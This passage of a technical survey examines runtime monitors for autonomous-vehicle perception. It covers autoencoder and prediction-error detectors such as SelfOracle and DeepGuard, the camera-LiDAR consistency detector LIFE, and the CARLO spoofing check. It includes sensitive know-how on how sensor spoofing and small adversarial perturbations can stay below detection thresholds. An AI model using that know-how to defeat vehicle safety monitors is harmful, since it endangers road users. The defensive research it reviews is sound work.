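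## Reconstruction and prediction error as signs of abnormal input

The methods in the previous section all need at least two sensors that view the same scene. A monitor based on reconstruction error or prediction error needs only one camera and a neural network trained on normal driving, and it treats a large error as a sign of abnormal input. A large error does not necessarily mean that perception has failed, because a car may still drive correctly through an unusual scene. The car may also misread an ordinary scene.

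### Copying an image through a short code

An autoencoder is a neural network in two halves. The encoder $f$ turns an image $x$ into a short list of numbers, the code $z = f(x)$, and the decoder $g$ turns the code back into an image, $x' = g(z)$. Engineers adjust both halves until the copies match the training images as closely as possible. The usual measure of the mismatch is the mean squared error. For an image of width $W$ and height $H$ with $C$ colour channels, it is

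$$d(x,x') = \frac{1}{WHC}\sum_{i,j,c}\big(x_c[i,j]-x'_c[i,j]\big)^2.$$

If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a copy that is off by 0.1 at every pixel has an error of 0.01.

*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) tested an autoencoder that compresses a colour image of 80 by 160 pixels, which contains 38,400 values, into a code of only two numbers. Two numbers cannot record every tree and kerb, so the decoder has to supply most of the picture from patterns it learned in training. If all the training images show sunny roads, the decoder will probably turn the code of a foggy night into something like a sunny road, and the copy will be poor.

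Suppose a camera has two pixels that are always equally bright in normal driving, somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6. An autoencoder with a one-number code can store their average brightness and use it for both pixels in the reconstruction, so normal images have no error. If the camera then records 0.9 and 0.1, the code is 0.5, both reconstructed pixels are 0.5, and the mean squared error is 0.16.

A variational autoencoder adds randomness to the code. For each number in it, the encoder gives a mean $\mu_k$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_k$, and the software draws the number from the corresponding normal distribution. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus the penalty

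$$\tfrac12\sum_k\big(\mu_k^2+\sigma_k^2-1-\ln\sigma_k^2\big),$$

which is zero when every mean is 0 and every standard deviation is 1. The penalty packs the codes of the training images into one region, and the random draws force the decoder to produce similar images from neighbouring codes. Ideally, an abnormal image then gets a code close to that of some normal image, and a copy that looks normal.

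Engineers can expect the network to copy abnormal images badly because it never receives any during training, but neither kind of training guarantees this.

### Forecasting the current image

A next-frame prediction network never receives the image that it has to produce. It takes the last $k$ images and forecasts the current one,

$$\hat{x}_t = P(x_{t-k},\dots,x_{t-1}),$$

and the prediction error is $d(x_t,\hat{x}_t)$, the same pixel measure as before. PredNet, which Lotter, Kreiman and Cox introduced in 2016, is a standard example. Each of its layers forecasts its own input and passes on only the part that the forecast got wrong.

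Reconstruction error and prediction error respond to different events. After a minute of thick fog, an autoencoder trained on sunny roads still reconstructs every frame badly. A prediction network has fog in its recent input and may forecast more fog, so its error can fall again soon after the fog sets in. When a car cuts in sharply on a sunny day, each image looks normal and the autoencoder reconstructs it well, but the prediction error is large because the forecast still has the car in its old lane. *EditWM* (2026), which describes a network that forecasts driving scenes, uses a car cutting in as its example of a change that a normal forecast leaves unexplained. The camera records the car correctly, so a large prediction error, like a large reconstruction error, can occur without any perception error.

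One way to reduce such alarms is to make the network estimate how uncertain each prediction is. *Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)* (2026), which concerns robots in general, divides the prediction error by the standard deviation that the network predicts and averages the result over several time steps. An error of 0.04 becomes 4 if the predicted deviation is 0.01, but 0.5 if it is 0.08. However, the predicted deviation may also grow in abnormal conditions, which would lower the score when it should rise.

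LIFE, the detector in the next section, combines prediction with a geometric check. Other monitors forecast the motion of each detected object instead of forecasting whole images.

### SelfOracle and the distribution of normal errors

Stocco and Calzana (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested both reconstruction and prediction error in a simulator. Their monitor, SelfOracle, compares each front-camera image with a reconstruction or a prediction of it, and is meant to raise an alarm several seconds before the car crashes or leaves the road. Three publicly available networks, DAVE-2, Epoch and Chauffeur, drove the car in turn. These networks compute steering angles directly from camera images without producing a list of objects, so Stocco and Calzana counted driving failures rather than perception errors.

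The simulator came from Udacity, an online education company. It has a lake track, a jungle track and a mountain track, and the cars drove at up to 30 miles per hour. Stocco and Calzana first drove ten laps of each track in sunshine and recorded 124,638 images for training. They then added rain, snow, fog, a day-night cycle, or that cycle combined with one kind of weather. The effects grew and faded over 60 seconds, and rain ranged from 100 to 10,000 simulated drops per second. They ran 72 simulations of two laps each, one for every combination of three driving networks, three tracks and eight conditions (these seven and the normal one).

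As in the pixel comparison of cameras and LiDAR, the threshold comes from normal data alone, but Stocco and Calzana fitted a curve to the normal errors instead of ranking them. They assumed that the error at each pixel roughly follows a normal distribution. The sum of the squared errors then roughly follows a gamma distribution, a skewed distribution of positive numbers with density

$$p(s)=\frac{\beta^\alpha}{\Gamma(\alpha)}\,s^{\alpha-1}e^{-\beta s}.$$

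Here $s$ is the reconstruction error of an image, and the software chooses $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to make the observed normal errors as probable as possible. If $F(s)$ is the share of the fitted distribution below $s$, and $\epsilon$ is the false alarm rate that the engineers will accept, the threshold is

$$\theta = F^{-1}(1-\epsilon).$$

For a variational autoencoder and the DAVE-2 data, the fit gave $\alpha = 15$ and $\beta = 392$, which correspond to an average error of 0.038 and a standard deviation of 0.010. The resulting threshold is 0.056 for $\epsilon$ = 5% and 0.065 for $\epsilon$ = 1%. The monitor compares an average of recent errors with this threshold, so that a single odd frame does not trigger it.

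To score the monitor, Stocco and Calzana cut the recordings into windows of 30 frames, about three seconds. A failure counts as detected only if the alarm comes in a window that ends 50 frames, or more than four seconds, before it. They tested four autoencoders and one next-frame predictor built from LSTM layers, which carry information forward from earlier frames:

| Network | Nominal rate $\epsilon$ | Detection rate | False alarms, altered weather | False alarms, normal tracks |
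|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | 5% | 77.0% | 11.9% | 4.6% |
| Variational autoencoder | 1% | 55.9% | 5.2% | 0.2% |
| Simple autoencoder | 5% | 72.4% | 10.6% | 5.2% |
| Simple autoencoder | 1% | 59.7% | 5.3% | 0.2% |
| Deep autoencoder | 5% | 55.9% | 6.1% | 4.5% |
| Deep autoencoder | 1% | 11.0% | 1.2% | 0.9% |
| Convolutional autoencoder | 5% | 3.6% | 0.5% | 2.2% |
| Convolutional autoencoder | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
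| Next-frame predictor | 5% | 9.8% | 0.7% | 0% |
| Next-frame predictor | 1% | 3.5% | 0.2% | 0% |

With figures rounded down, Stocco and Calzana report that the variational autoencoder had a detection rate of 77% at a false alarm rate of 11%, and 55% at 5%. Their reimplementation of DeepRoad, an earlier method that compares features of a new image with those of the training images, detected 33% at a false alarm rate of 10%.

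The next-frame predictor's very poor results in the table seem to come from its threshold rather than its score. The fitted threshold was so high that the score rarely exceeded it. A common way to judge a score without choosing a threshold is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failing case scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The predictor reached 0.915, almost the same as the variational autoencoder's 0.924.

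### More alarms than the nominal rate

With a nominal false alarm rate of 5%, the variational autoencoder raised false alarms in 4.6% of windows on the normal tracks but in 11.9% in altered weather. The nominal rate applies only to sunny laps. In the altered simulations, a window counts as normal if no failure follows soon, even if it is snowing. An alarm in light snow can therefore count as false even though it correctly detects unusual input. Stocco and Calzana expected the increase for this reason.

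Even on the normal tracks, the nominal 5% and the measured 4.6% are not directly comparable, because the nominal rate applies to single frames and the measured rate to windows of 30. If each frame had an independent 5% chance of an alarm, 79% of the windows would contain at least one. The measured rate is lower because neighbouring frames have similar errors and the smoothing averages out brief peaks.

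The 11.9% also leaves out many alarms. Stocco and Calzana excluded false alarms that directly followed another false alarm, reasoning that the car would already be responding. They counted 8,649 normal windows for the variational autoencoder at the 5% setting, but 16,242 for the convolutional autoencoder at the 1% setting, which raised no alarms and so had none to exclude. If all the missing windows were repeated false alarms, as the exclusion rule implies, the variational autoencoder raised an alarm in about 53% of the normal windows in altered weather. It may be sensible for a car to slow down for half of a snowy drive, but alarms this frequent are poor predictors of any particular crash.

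Stocco and Calzana qualify their other main result, that the monitor could predict failures up to six seconds ahead. The added weather intensified gradually, so the images were already unusual long before the car failed. A sudden hazard would not provide this early warning.

### Safety guards, image repair and attack detection

*DeepGuard* (Hussain, Ali and Hong, 2021) kept most of this design and added automatic responses. It used the same simulator, tracks and driving networks. With a variational autoencoder and a nominal rate of 5%, DeepGuard detected 80% of failures with 13% false alarms for Epoch, 83% with 14% for DAVE-2 and 93% with 9% for Chauffeur. Across all three networks, it detected 84% with 12% false alarms, compared with SelfOracle's 77% with 12%. The comparison is weak because its SelfOracle counts are identical to those that Stocco and Calzana had published from different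 simulation runs.

DeepGuard's response depends on the reconstruction error. Between 0.05 and 0.059, it lets the car recover by itself or warns the driver that the car is leaving its lane. From 0.059 it also slows the car, and from 0.069 it applies the emergency brake and hands control to the driver. These responses prevented 86% to 91% of the failures that DeepGuard had predicted, depending on the driving network and the autoencoder. For the Epoch driving network, DeepGuard predicted 80% of failures and prevented 89% of those, or about 71% of all failures. The thresholds are absolute error values for particular networks and simulated images, so engineers would have to reset them for a different camera.

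Autoencoders can also repair images. *DriveGuard*, by Papachristodoulou, Kyrkou and Theocharides, trained one to recover clean images from copies damaged by random noise, lines or blank regions. The best version also receives the previous frame, so it can fill a blank region with what was there a moment earlier. *DriveGuard* tested the repaired images on a segmentation network, which labels every pixel as road, car, pedestrian and so on. On synthetic driving scenes, the network labelled about 75% of pixels correctly in undamaged images. In repaired images, it stayed above 70% for all but extreme damage and above 60% even then.

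Papachristodoulou and colleagues repair images but leave detection to other work. A repaired image may even hide a problem. If a pedestrian steps out behind a blank region, the repair can only fill that region with the empty road from the previous frame.

Their experiments do contain a useful warning about pixel error. They trained the same autoencoder once to minimise the mean squared error and once to maximise structural similarity (SSIM), which compares small windows of two images $x$ and $y$:

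$$\text{SSIM}=\frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y+c_1)(2\sigma_{xy}+c_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+c_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+c_2)}.$$

The means $\mu$ measure brightness, the variances $\sigma^2$ measure contrast, the covariance $\sigma_{xy}$ measures whether the patterns match, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants. When both autoencoders repaired the same images, the segmentation network labelled more pixels correctly in the images repaired by the one trained on SSIM (61% against 57%), even though that autoencoder had the larger pixel error (0.0019 against 0.0017).

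*Reconstruction-Based Adversarial Attack Detection in Vision-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (2023) applies reconstruction error to adversarial images, which an attacker alters to change a network's output. The target is again DAVE-2, and the detector flags an image if its reconstruction error exceeds 0.035. The paper reports high accuracy and concludes that autoencoders can detect any attack that perturbs the image. Its "false detection rate" counts adversarial images that change the steering but pass as normal. It therefore measures dangerous misses, not how often the detector would interrupt normal driving.

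*Cyberattack Resilience of Autonomous Vehicle Sensor Systems* (2025) uses the CARLA driving simulator to test EfficientAD, a detector that compares image features instead of pixels. A student network learns to reproduce a teacher network's features on normal images, and a large mismatch on a new image raises the anomaly score. The average score for camera images rose from 0.00 to 0.38 under attack, and the study reports over 95% detection with fewer than 5% false alarms. But the camera attack turned 80% of the pixels black or white at random, which software could detect by counting black and white pixels, so the result does not show how well EfficientAD would detect a subtle attack.

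### Unfamiliar input and wrong output

Researchers call input that is unlike the training data out-of-distribution. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) proposed detecting out-of-model-scope input instead, meaning input for which the model's output is wrong, whether or not the input is unusual. In their experiments, very good results at detecting unfamiliar input could give a false impression of safety, and could not be used to identify the monitor that was best at detecting errors.

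The difference is large in at least one recent driving test. Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, examined VAD, a network that plans a car's path from camera images. They counted a frame as a failure if the planned path was on average more than 2 metres from the human driver's over three seconds, or hit something that the human driver avoided. About 31% of 5,119 frames from nuScenes qualified. To measure novelty, they fitted a distribution to the network's internal features on training data and scored new frames by how improbable their features were. They also trained monitors directly on labelled failures, and repeated the test on LaneSegNet, which maps lanes and which they counted as failing when its matched lanes were off by more than half a metre on average:

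| Monitor | AUROC, VAD | AUROC, LaneSegNet |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty of internal features | 0.50 to 0.53 | 0.64 to 0.73 |
| Trained on failures, internal features | 0.84 | 0.75 to 0.78 |
| Trained on failures, outputs and (for VAD) the car's motion and driving command | 0.90 | 0.83 |

For VAD, novelty predicted failures little better than chance. This is only indirect evidence about reconstruction error, which Advani and colleagues did not test, but their novelty score rests on the same assumption that unusual input leads to errors. The results for trained monitors should also be discounted somewhat. When Advani and colleagues defined failure as a planned path heading in the wrong direction, the driving command alone scored 0.80, because such failures are common in turns. Among sharp turns, every monitor was close to chance. A monitor can therefore score well by learning which situations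 are difficult, even if it cannot tell which difficult frames will lead to failure.

### A harmless new scene

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) points out that a model may handle unfamiliar input well. For example, SelfOracle raised extra alarms in mild weather even though the driving network stayed on the road. The autoencoder and the driving network share only their training images. *MarMot* (2023), which uses SelfOracle's four autoencoders as a baseline for another monitor, also trains them on the driving network's images because engineers would most likely do so in practice. If the driving network can handle light snow but the autoencoder cannot reconstruct it well, the monitor raises a false alarm.

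Engineers could add light snow to the autoencoder's training data, but this would also lower the score when light snow causes a failure. DeepGuard's graded responses make false alarms less disruptive, since a mild anomaly leads to a warning rather than emergency braking. A monitor trained on failures addresses the cause of false alarms more directly, because it can learn which unusual scenes the driving network handles. The results for VAD support this approach, though only for kinds of failure that occur in the training data.

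### A familiar scene that the model misreads

Reconstruction error can also miss failures on ordinary input. Grewal and colleagues tested this by running deliberately faulty versions of DAVE-2 in the same simulator. On sunny tracks, SelfOracle detected on average 57% of the failures, compared with 84% in moderate weather and 95% in extreme weather. The 57% is the mean of 82% detected one second before the failure, 49% at two seconds and 41% at three. The monitor probably reacts late because the view becomes unusual only as the model's error makes the car drift towards the edge of the road.

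Grewal and colleagues propose a deep ensemble as the remedy. Engineers train several driving networks from different random starting points and use the variance of their steering angles as the monitor's score. When the variance is low, the networks can probably handle the input. An ensemble of ten detected 95% of the failures on sunny tracks, while an ensemble of five detected 92% and took 2.5 milliseconds per image, against 12.8 for SelfOracle. However, the ensembles consisted of newly trained networks that drove reliably, while faulty networks produced the failures. The result therefore shows that reliable networks produce different steering angles for images recorded by a failing car, but not that a network's own uncertainty would reveal a mistake that all copies of it share.

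Models are rarely perfect even on their training data, as *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) notes, so a monitor that treats all training images as normal learns to accept some that the model misreads. Guérin and colleagues found that removing the misread images from the monitor's training data produced better monitors.

### A small perturbation

An adversarial change can alter a network's output while barely altering the image. Suppose an attacker changes every pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels, or 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the autoencoder's copy stays the same and the change is unrelated to the existing errors, the reconstruction error rises by at most $0.031^2$, or about 0.001. That is a tenth of the standard deviation that Stocco and Calzana found for normal images. Even if the attacker shapes the change to raise the error as much as possible,

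$$\sqrt{d_{\text{new}}}\le\sqrt{d_{\text{old}}}+0.031,$$

so an average image would go from 0.038 to at most 0.052, still below the 5% threshold of 0.056. The claim in the 2023 study that autoencoders detect any perturbation is therefore too broad. They can do so only if normal errors are very small compared with the effect of the attack.

A change confined to a small area goes undetected in the same way. A pedestrian 20 pixels wide and 50 high covers 0.2% of a KITTI image. If all those pixels were wrong by half the brightness range, the error of the whole image would rise by only 0.0005.

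The proposed remedies check for effects on perception instead of changes in pixels. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* compares the outputs of several vision tasks, such as detecting objects and outlining them, because an attack may change one and not the other. *Detecting Adversarial Examples in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems using Variational Autoencoder for Regression* (Cai, Li and Koutsoukos, 2020) ties the autoencoder to the quantity the system must estimate and combines it with conformal prediction, which ranks a new score among scores from normal calibration data. If only 3 of 999 calibration scores are at least as high, the new image gets a value of (3 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.4%. Ranking avoids assuming a gamma distribution, but it cannot help if the attack leaves the underlying score unchanged. In DriveGuard's results, SSIM was a better guide to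 segmentation quality than pixel error, but those results come from heavy, visible damage, not small adversarial changes.

### An anomaly that the network copies well

In the two-pixel example, glare might push both pixels to 1.0. The code becomes 1.0 and the reconstruction error is zero, although no normal image was brighter than 0.6. Bouman and Heskes (2025) show in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* that this is a general weakness. A linear autoencoder, which uses only weighted sums, in effect learns a flat surface through the normal data. If the data are centred on zero, its copy is $x' = UU^\top x$, where the columns of $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the surface. Any point on the surface has zero error, however far it lies from the normal data. Bouman and Heskes also show on tabular data and real images that autoencoders can, in practice, perfectly copy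 anomalies far from the normal data.

A small code limits how much abnormal detail an autoencoder can copy, which may be one reason for SelfOracle's results with variational autoencoders. DriveGuard uses extra connections that let detail bypass the code to improve its repairs. Such connections would probably make an autoencoder trained only on normal images worse at detecting abnormal ones.

A monitor can also check the code itself. In the example, a code of 1.0 lies far outside the normal range of 0.4 to 0.6, so the monitor would flag the glare even though the network copies it perfectly. *Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)* computes two anomaly scores, one from the prediction error and one from the network's internal estimate of how the robot is behaving. Each is a Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a value lies from the normal average in units of normal variation.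 Checking the code catches the well-reconstructed anomalies that Bouman and Heskes describe only if the encoder gives them unusual codes, and it still measures novelty. In tests by Advani and colleagues, unusual internal features barely predicted VAD's planning failures.

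## LIFE: geometry and learned prediction in one detector

Liu and Park (2021), in *Seeing is Not Always Believing*, combined both kinds of test in one monitor called LIFE. Two of its three parts compare camera and LiDAR data, and the third compares recorded sensor data with a trained network's prediction. Hallyburton and colleagues describe LIFE as a preprocessing step, which checks the data before the main perception software uses them. Liu and Park designed it to identify faults and miscalibrations as well as attacks on either sensor.

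The monitor needs a central LiDAR with a wide view and stereo cameras facing in every direction. This is demanding because neighbouring cameras in a typical ring overlap little. Jakobsen, Knudsen and Andersen note in *Analysis of Sensor Attacks Against Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) that extra cameras take up space, cost money and must be synchronized, although they expect current technology to handle the synchronization.

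### The trouble with a primary sensor

According to Jakobsen and colleagues, Liu and Park started from the observation that researchers had tested most attacks on a single type of sensor, while real vehicles combine several. Fusion can also make an attack on one sensor more damaging. F-PointNet, a well-known fusion algorithm, first finds objects in the camera image and then examines the LiDAR points in the corresponding part of 3D space. If an attacker blinds the camera, the algorithm can't identify which regions to examine, and it can miss a car on which the LiDAR has recorded hundreds of points. Liu and Park concluded that any fusion algorithm that projects one sensor's data onto the other's is much more vulnerable to attacks on the sensor it treats as primary.

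A monitor can avoid this weakness by checking each sensor's data against the other's. According to Jakobsen and colleagues, LIFE maps features between the camera and LiDAR data and analyses any it cannot find in both. An object that appears only in the LiDAR data is then as suspicious as one that appears only in the image.

### Object matching

The first part projects objects detected in the LiDAR data into the camera's front view and checks whether they match the objects detected separately in the camera data. An object without a counterpart is a sign of a false object, a missed object or a large sideways error.

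Neither Hallyburton and colleagues nor Jakobsen and colleagues state how closely two objects must agree to count as a match. Zhang and colleagues' baseline, which works in much the same way, requires an overlap of 0.5 or 0.7, so those thresholds give an idea of how such a test behaves.

Timing alone can cause a mismatch. Chen (2021), in *Cross Modal Matching CNN for Autonomous Driving Sensor Data Monitoring*, shows boxes from the two sensors lying side by side on the same vehicle because the camera and LiDAR were poorly synchronized. If two boxes have the same height and the same width $w$, and one is shifted sideways by $s$, their overlap is

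$$\frac{w-s}{w+s}.$$

A car 4 metres long that crosses the road 20 metres ahead at 36 km/h is 144 pixels wide in an image taken with KITTI's focal length. If the LiDAR data are a tenth of a second old, the car has moved 1 metre, or 36 pixels, and the overlap between the camera and LiDAR boxes is 108/180, or 0.6. The boxes match with a limit of 0.5 but not with a limit of 0.7, although both sensors recorded the car correctly.

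Object matching is also a weak test of distance, because projecting an object into the image discards its distance. Suppose the LiDAR places a car at 26 metres when it is 20 metres away. Its projected box is 77% as wide and as high as the camera's box and lies mostly inside it, so the overlap is still above 0.5 and the two detections appear to match despite the error.

### Corresponding points

The second part checks distance. It picks out a small set of feature points in the camera images, usually distinctive details that software can find in both images, such as the corner of a number plate. It calculates their 3D positions by stereo matching, as described earlier, looks for a LiDAR point that corresponds to each, and compares the stereo depth with a depth image made from the LiDAR data. In the example above, feature points on the car would have a depth of 20 metres and the LiDAR points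 a depth of 26. At that distance, half a pixel of matching error changes the stereo depth by only about 0.5 metres, so a well-chosen tolerance would expose the 6-metre error.

Zhang and colleagues compared depth at every pixel with a LiDAR measurement. LIFE makes fewer comparisons, at points where stereo matching is most reliable. Blank walls and plain asphalt have few distinctive details, so LIFE may leave large parts of a scene unchecked.

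The LiDAR data are sparse too. If 4% of pixels have a LiDAR measurement, as in KITTI, a feature point has roughly a 4% chance of landing exactly on one, so the software has to search the surrounding pixels or fill in the gaps. A 5×5 pixel square contains one measurement on average, but near the edge of an object that measurement may belong to the background.

Because LIFE starts from the camera, it could detect missing LiDAR points when a cluster of feature points has no LiDAR counterparts, provided that its rule counts a missing counterpart as a problem. The monitor by Zhang and colleagues instead skips pixels without a measurement. LIFE's rule would also have to tolerate surfaces that return few pulses. A completely blinded camera supplies no feature points, so a rule that counts only wrong depths would miss this failure.

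### Sensor reliability evaluation

Hallyburton and colleagues describe LIFE's third part in two ways. In their overview of defences, they say it uses machine-learned prediction algorithms to compare predicted with captured sensor data. Later, when discussing whether LIFE could detect their own attack, they write that this part projects LiDAR data into the image plane and compares the result with the camera's view. *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of attacks on LiDAR perception, gives the first description.

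The two descriptions are compatible if the network predicts one sensor's data from the other's, or if the software projects the LiDAR data into an image before forecasting the next one. An account by Jakobsen and colleagues suggests forecasting. They report that Liu and Park noted an attacker would have to change the camera and LiDAR data gradually, because LIFE would detect sudden shifts. A forecast based on earlier frames would explain this, whereas a comparison of simultaneous camera and LiDAR data would not depend on how quickly the data changed.

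None of these accounts names the prediction network or gives its error measure or threshold. The name of this part suggests that Liu and Park wanted to judge each sensor separately, which the two geometric checks cannot do. If the camera image matches its prediction but the LiDAR scan does not, the LiDAR is more likely to be the source of the problem.

### A false car on an empty road

If an attacker spoofs a car 8 metres ahead on an empty road, the LiDAR detector reports the car but the camera detector does not, so object matching finds no counterpart for it. At KITTI's focal length, a real car at that distance, 1.8 metres wide and 1.5 metres high, would fill a box of about 162 by 135 pixels in the camera image. Hallyburton and colleagues call this kind of attack naive because the attacker does not try to keep the LiDAR and camera data consistent, and they accept that LIFE is well suited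 to detecting it.

The corresponding points may be much weaker evidence. An attack with 200 false points covers fewer than 1% of the pixels in the box. If the points are spread evenly, a 5-by-5 search around a feature point has about a one in five chance of finding one. A lane marking with ten feature points would then give about two wrong depths. Whether two are enough to detect the attack depends on the threshold and on how many other feature points in the image disagree for ordinary reasons.

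A forecast from earlier LiDAR scans would contain no car at 8 metres, so the first scan with the false car would produce a large prediction error. If the false car stayed in place, later forecasts would probably include it and the error would fall. An attacker could reduce the first error by making the car appear in the distance and then approach at a normal speed. Object matching would still show that the car was missing from the camera image.

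### A LiDAR that has turned by one degree

A miscalibrated LiDAR produces a different pattern. *Robust Long-Range Perception* (2024) lists vibration, impacts and heat as causes of miscalibration. In its example, a deviation of 5 milliradians, less than a third of a degree, moves a point 450 metres away by 2.25 metres. That is wider than a car, and it matters for heavy trucks because of their long stopping distances.

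The one-degree knock from the earlier examples shifts every projected object near the centre of a KITTI image by about 12.6 pixels, whatever its distance. A distant car occupies fewer pixels, so the same shift takes up more of its width. The formula above gives these overlaps for a car 1.8 metres wide, viewed from behind:

| Distance | Width in the image | Overlap after the turn |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 130 pixels | 0.82 |
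| 20 m | 65 pixels | 0.68 |
| 30 m | 43 pixels | 0.55 |
| 50 m | 26 pixels | 0.35 |

With an overlap limit of 0.5, object matching would accept nearby cars and reject those beyond about 34 metres. A rejected car would look like two errors, one object that only the camera detected and another that only the LiDAR detected. In slow city traffic with every car close by, object matching might raise no alarm.

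The corresponding points should be better at detecting the fault, because the shift pairs the edges of objects with background depths. On a car 20 metres away, the shift affects a strip along one side, about a fifth of the car's width. If the background is 40 metres away, the depths of the feature points in that strip differ from the LiDAR depths by 20 metres. The strip may contain many feature points, because distinctive details often lie near edges.

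The third part's result depends on which description is right. A network that forecasts LiDAR scans from earlier LiDAR scans would detect the knock when it happened, but afterwards the forecasts and the new scans would both be turned by one degree and would match again. A comparison with the camera's view would keep showing the shift. The first design would therefore miss a fault that was already present when the vehicle started, while the second might catch it.

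### Combining three verdicts

How LIFE combines the three results into one decision matters a great deal, and neither Hallyburton and colleagues nor Jakobsen and colleagues describe the rule. Two simple candidates show what is at stake. Suppose each part has a false alarm rate of 1% and the parts make their mistakes independently:

| Rule | False alarm rate | Detection rate if every part detects 90% | Detection rate if only one part can detect the error, and does so 90% of the time |
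|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm if any part objects | 2.97% | 99.9% | 90.2% |
| Alarm if at least two parts object | 0.03% | 97.2% | 1.8% |

At ten frames a second, the first rule gives a false alarm about every 3.4 seconds and the second about every five and a half minutes. The second rule is clearly better for errors that affect all three parts, but it nearly always misses errors that only one part can detect. The turned LiDAR in city traffic could be such an error if the third part only forecasts.

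When a car cuts in sharply, the first rule has the opposite problem. It would raise a false alarm because of the forecast alone, even if both geometric checks showed good agreement. A sensible design might give the geometric checks more weight here, since they use direct evidence that the car is there.

The independence assumption is also optimistic. All the parts that project LiDAR data into the image use the same calibration, and poor synchronization can disrupt object matching and the corresponding points at the same time. False alarms would then coincide more often than the second rule's 0.03%.

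### High detection rates and missing false alarm rates

Liu and Park tested LIFE on LiDAR data and stereo images. Jakobsen and colleagues report the resulting detection rates:

| Attack | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| Attacks on the camera | 100% |
| LiDAR spoofing | 97% |
| LiDAR saturation | 96% |

Saturation means shining enough light at the LiDAR to overwhelm its receiver. In experiments that Jakobsen and colleagues review, weak light produced false points at random positions, while strong light blinded the LiDAR across part of its field of view. They note that a LiDAR can easily recognise saturation by itself, which makes the 96% for saturation less impressive. The 97% for spoofing is more informative, because a false point looks like any other LiDAR measurement.

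Jakobsen and colleagues give no false alarm rates, and without them the detection rates are little help in judging whether a vehicle could use LIFE. They also don't say how Liu and Park simulated the attacks, how many points the spoofing added, or how far away it placed them. In a table of countermeasures, they say this kind of consistency check also prevents "relay and rotation" attacks, but they give no rates for those.

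Neither Jakobsen and colleagues nor Hallyburton and colleagues report any rates for faults or miscalibration. The design covers these errors, and the geometry gives good reason to expect it to detect some of them, but the available rates are only for attacks. The 97% can't be assumed to hold for a loose LiDAR bracket, which may cause small disagreements across the whole scene instead of one conspicuous false object.

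Hallyburton and colleagues wrote that Liu and Park had evaluated LIFE with naive spoofing "without analysing spoofing performance", and *Navigating Threats* repeats this judgement in very similar words. The judgement is hard to reconcile with a published detection rate of 97% unless it means that Liu and Park did not examine how performance changed with features of the attack, such as the number of false points or their distance.

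Hallyburton and colleagues rebuilt and tested three other defences, but they did not run LIFE and assessed it only by reasoning about its design. One of the rebuilt defences performed worse than its inventors had reported, partly because the original tests had used ground-truth labels, which a vehicle does not have on the road. This result is not evidence against LIFE, but it is a reason to test LIFE independently.

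Hallyburton also told ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International, a trade magazine, that stereo cameras were more likely to reliably check LiDAR. However, no software had been validated well enough to determine whether the camera and LiDAR data agreed, or what a vehicle should do if they did not. A detection rate does not show how the vehicle should respond.

### Errors that Liu and Park expected to miss

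Liu and Park acknowledged that LIFE often fails when most of the false LiDAR points lie behind or very close to a real object above the ground. The projected points then fall on or beside an object that the camera has also recorded, so object matching is less likely to find a mismatch. Checking corresponding points offers little protection if there are no feature points where the false ones appear. Hallyburton and colleagues later designed an attack that exploits this kind of placement, and *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion for Autonomous Vehicles*, by Duke's Cyber-Physical Systems Lab, says only that the attack appears able to pass LIFE.

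Another acknowledged limit of LIFE is adversarial examples, which exploit the software that interprets sensor data instead of the sensors themselves. In one experiment that Jakobsen and colleagues cite, black and white stickers made a network classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign in 87.5% of tests. The camera recorded the stickers accurately and the LiDAR measured a real sign, so LIFE would have had no sensor malfunction to find.

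This limit may be slightly overstated for some attacks. If a printed pattern hides a car from the camera detector but not from the LiDAR detector, object matching should find a LiDAR object with no camera match. That depends on which camera detector LIFE uses, since a pattern designed against the vehicle's main detector might not affect a different one. Object matching would miss an object shaped to evade both detectors, because neither would report it.

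## Checks within one kind of sensor: shadows, motion and agreement between models

LIFE needs a LiDAR and several cameras, all in working order. Other monitors use only one kind of sensor and check its data against conditions that should hold in any real scene. For example, a solid object blocks laser light, a car moves along a continuous path, and two models that process the same image should find the same objects.

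Each of these rules can fit ordinary traffic poorly. A parked van can hide half of a pedestrian, a car can come out from behind a lorry with no tracking history, and a person on an electric scooter moves more like a cyclist than a walker. A monitor that raises an alarm in such cases will be hard to use, even if it detects many attacks.

### Laser light that passes through a car

A real car just ahead of the vehicle returns about 2,000 LiDAR points, but an attacker can make a detector report a car there with only 60. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2020) explains that detectors learn to accept sparse cars because distant cars and cars behind other cars return few points, but do not learn that a car 5 to 8 metres ahead with nothing in front of it must return many. Sun and colleagues used partly hidden cars as templates for fake ones and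 fooled three detectors of different designs about 80% of the time.

Their monitor, CARLO, takes each box that the detector reports and checks whether laser light got through it. The more thorough of its two tests divides the box into cubes 25 cm wide. A cube counts as free if a beam crossed it on the way to a point further on, and the score is the share of free cubes:

$$f = \frac{\text{free cubes in the box}}{\text{all cubes in the box}}.$$

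Light stops at the outer surface of a real car, so most of the cubes inside are not free. Most beams aimed at a fake car pass through to the road or buildings behind it, so most of its cubes are free. Sun and colleagues compared real cars from KITTI with 600 simulated fakes, and the two sets of scores did not overlap, even with an allowance for badly fitted boxes. But tracing the beams took about 100 milliseconds per car, as long as KITTI's LiDAR takes to complete a whole scan.

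The quicker test only counts points. It takes every point in the wedge of space that runs from the LiDAR through the box and beyond, and computes the share that lies behind the box:

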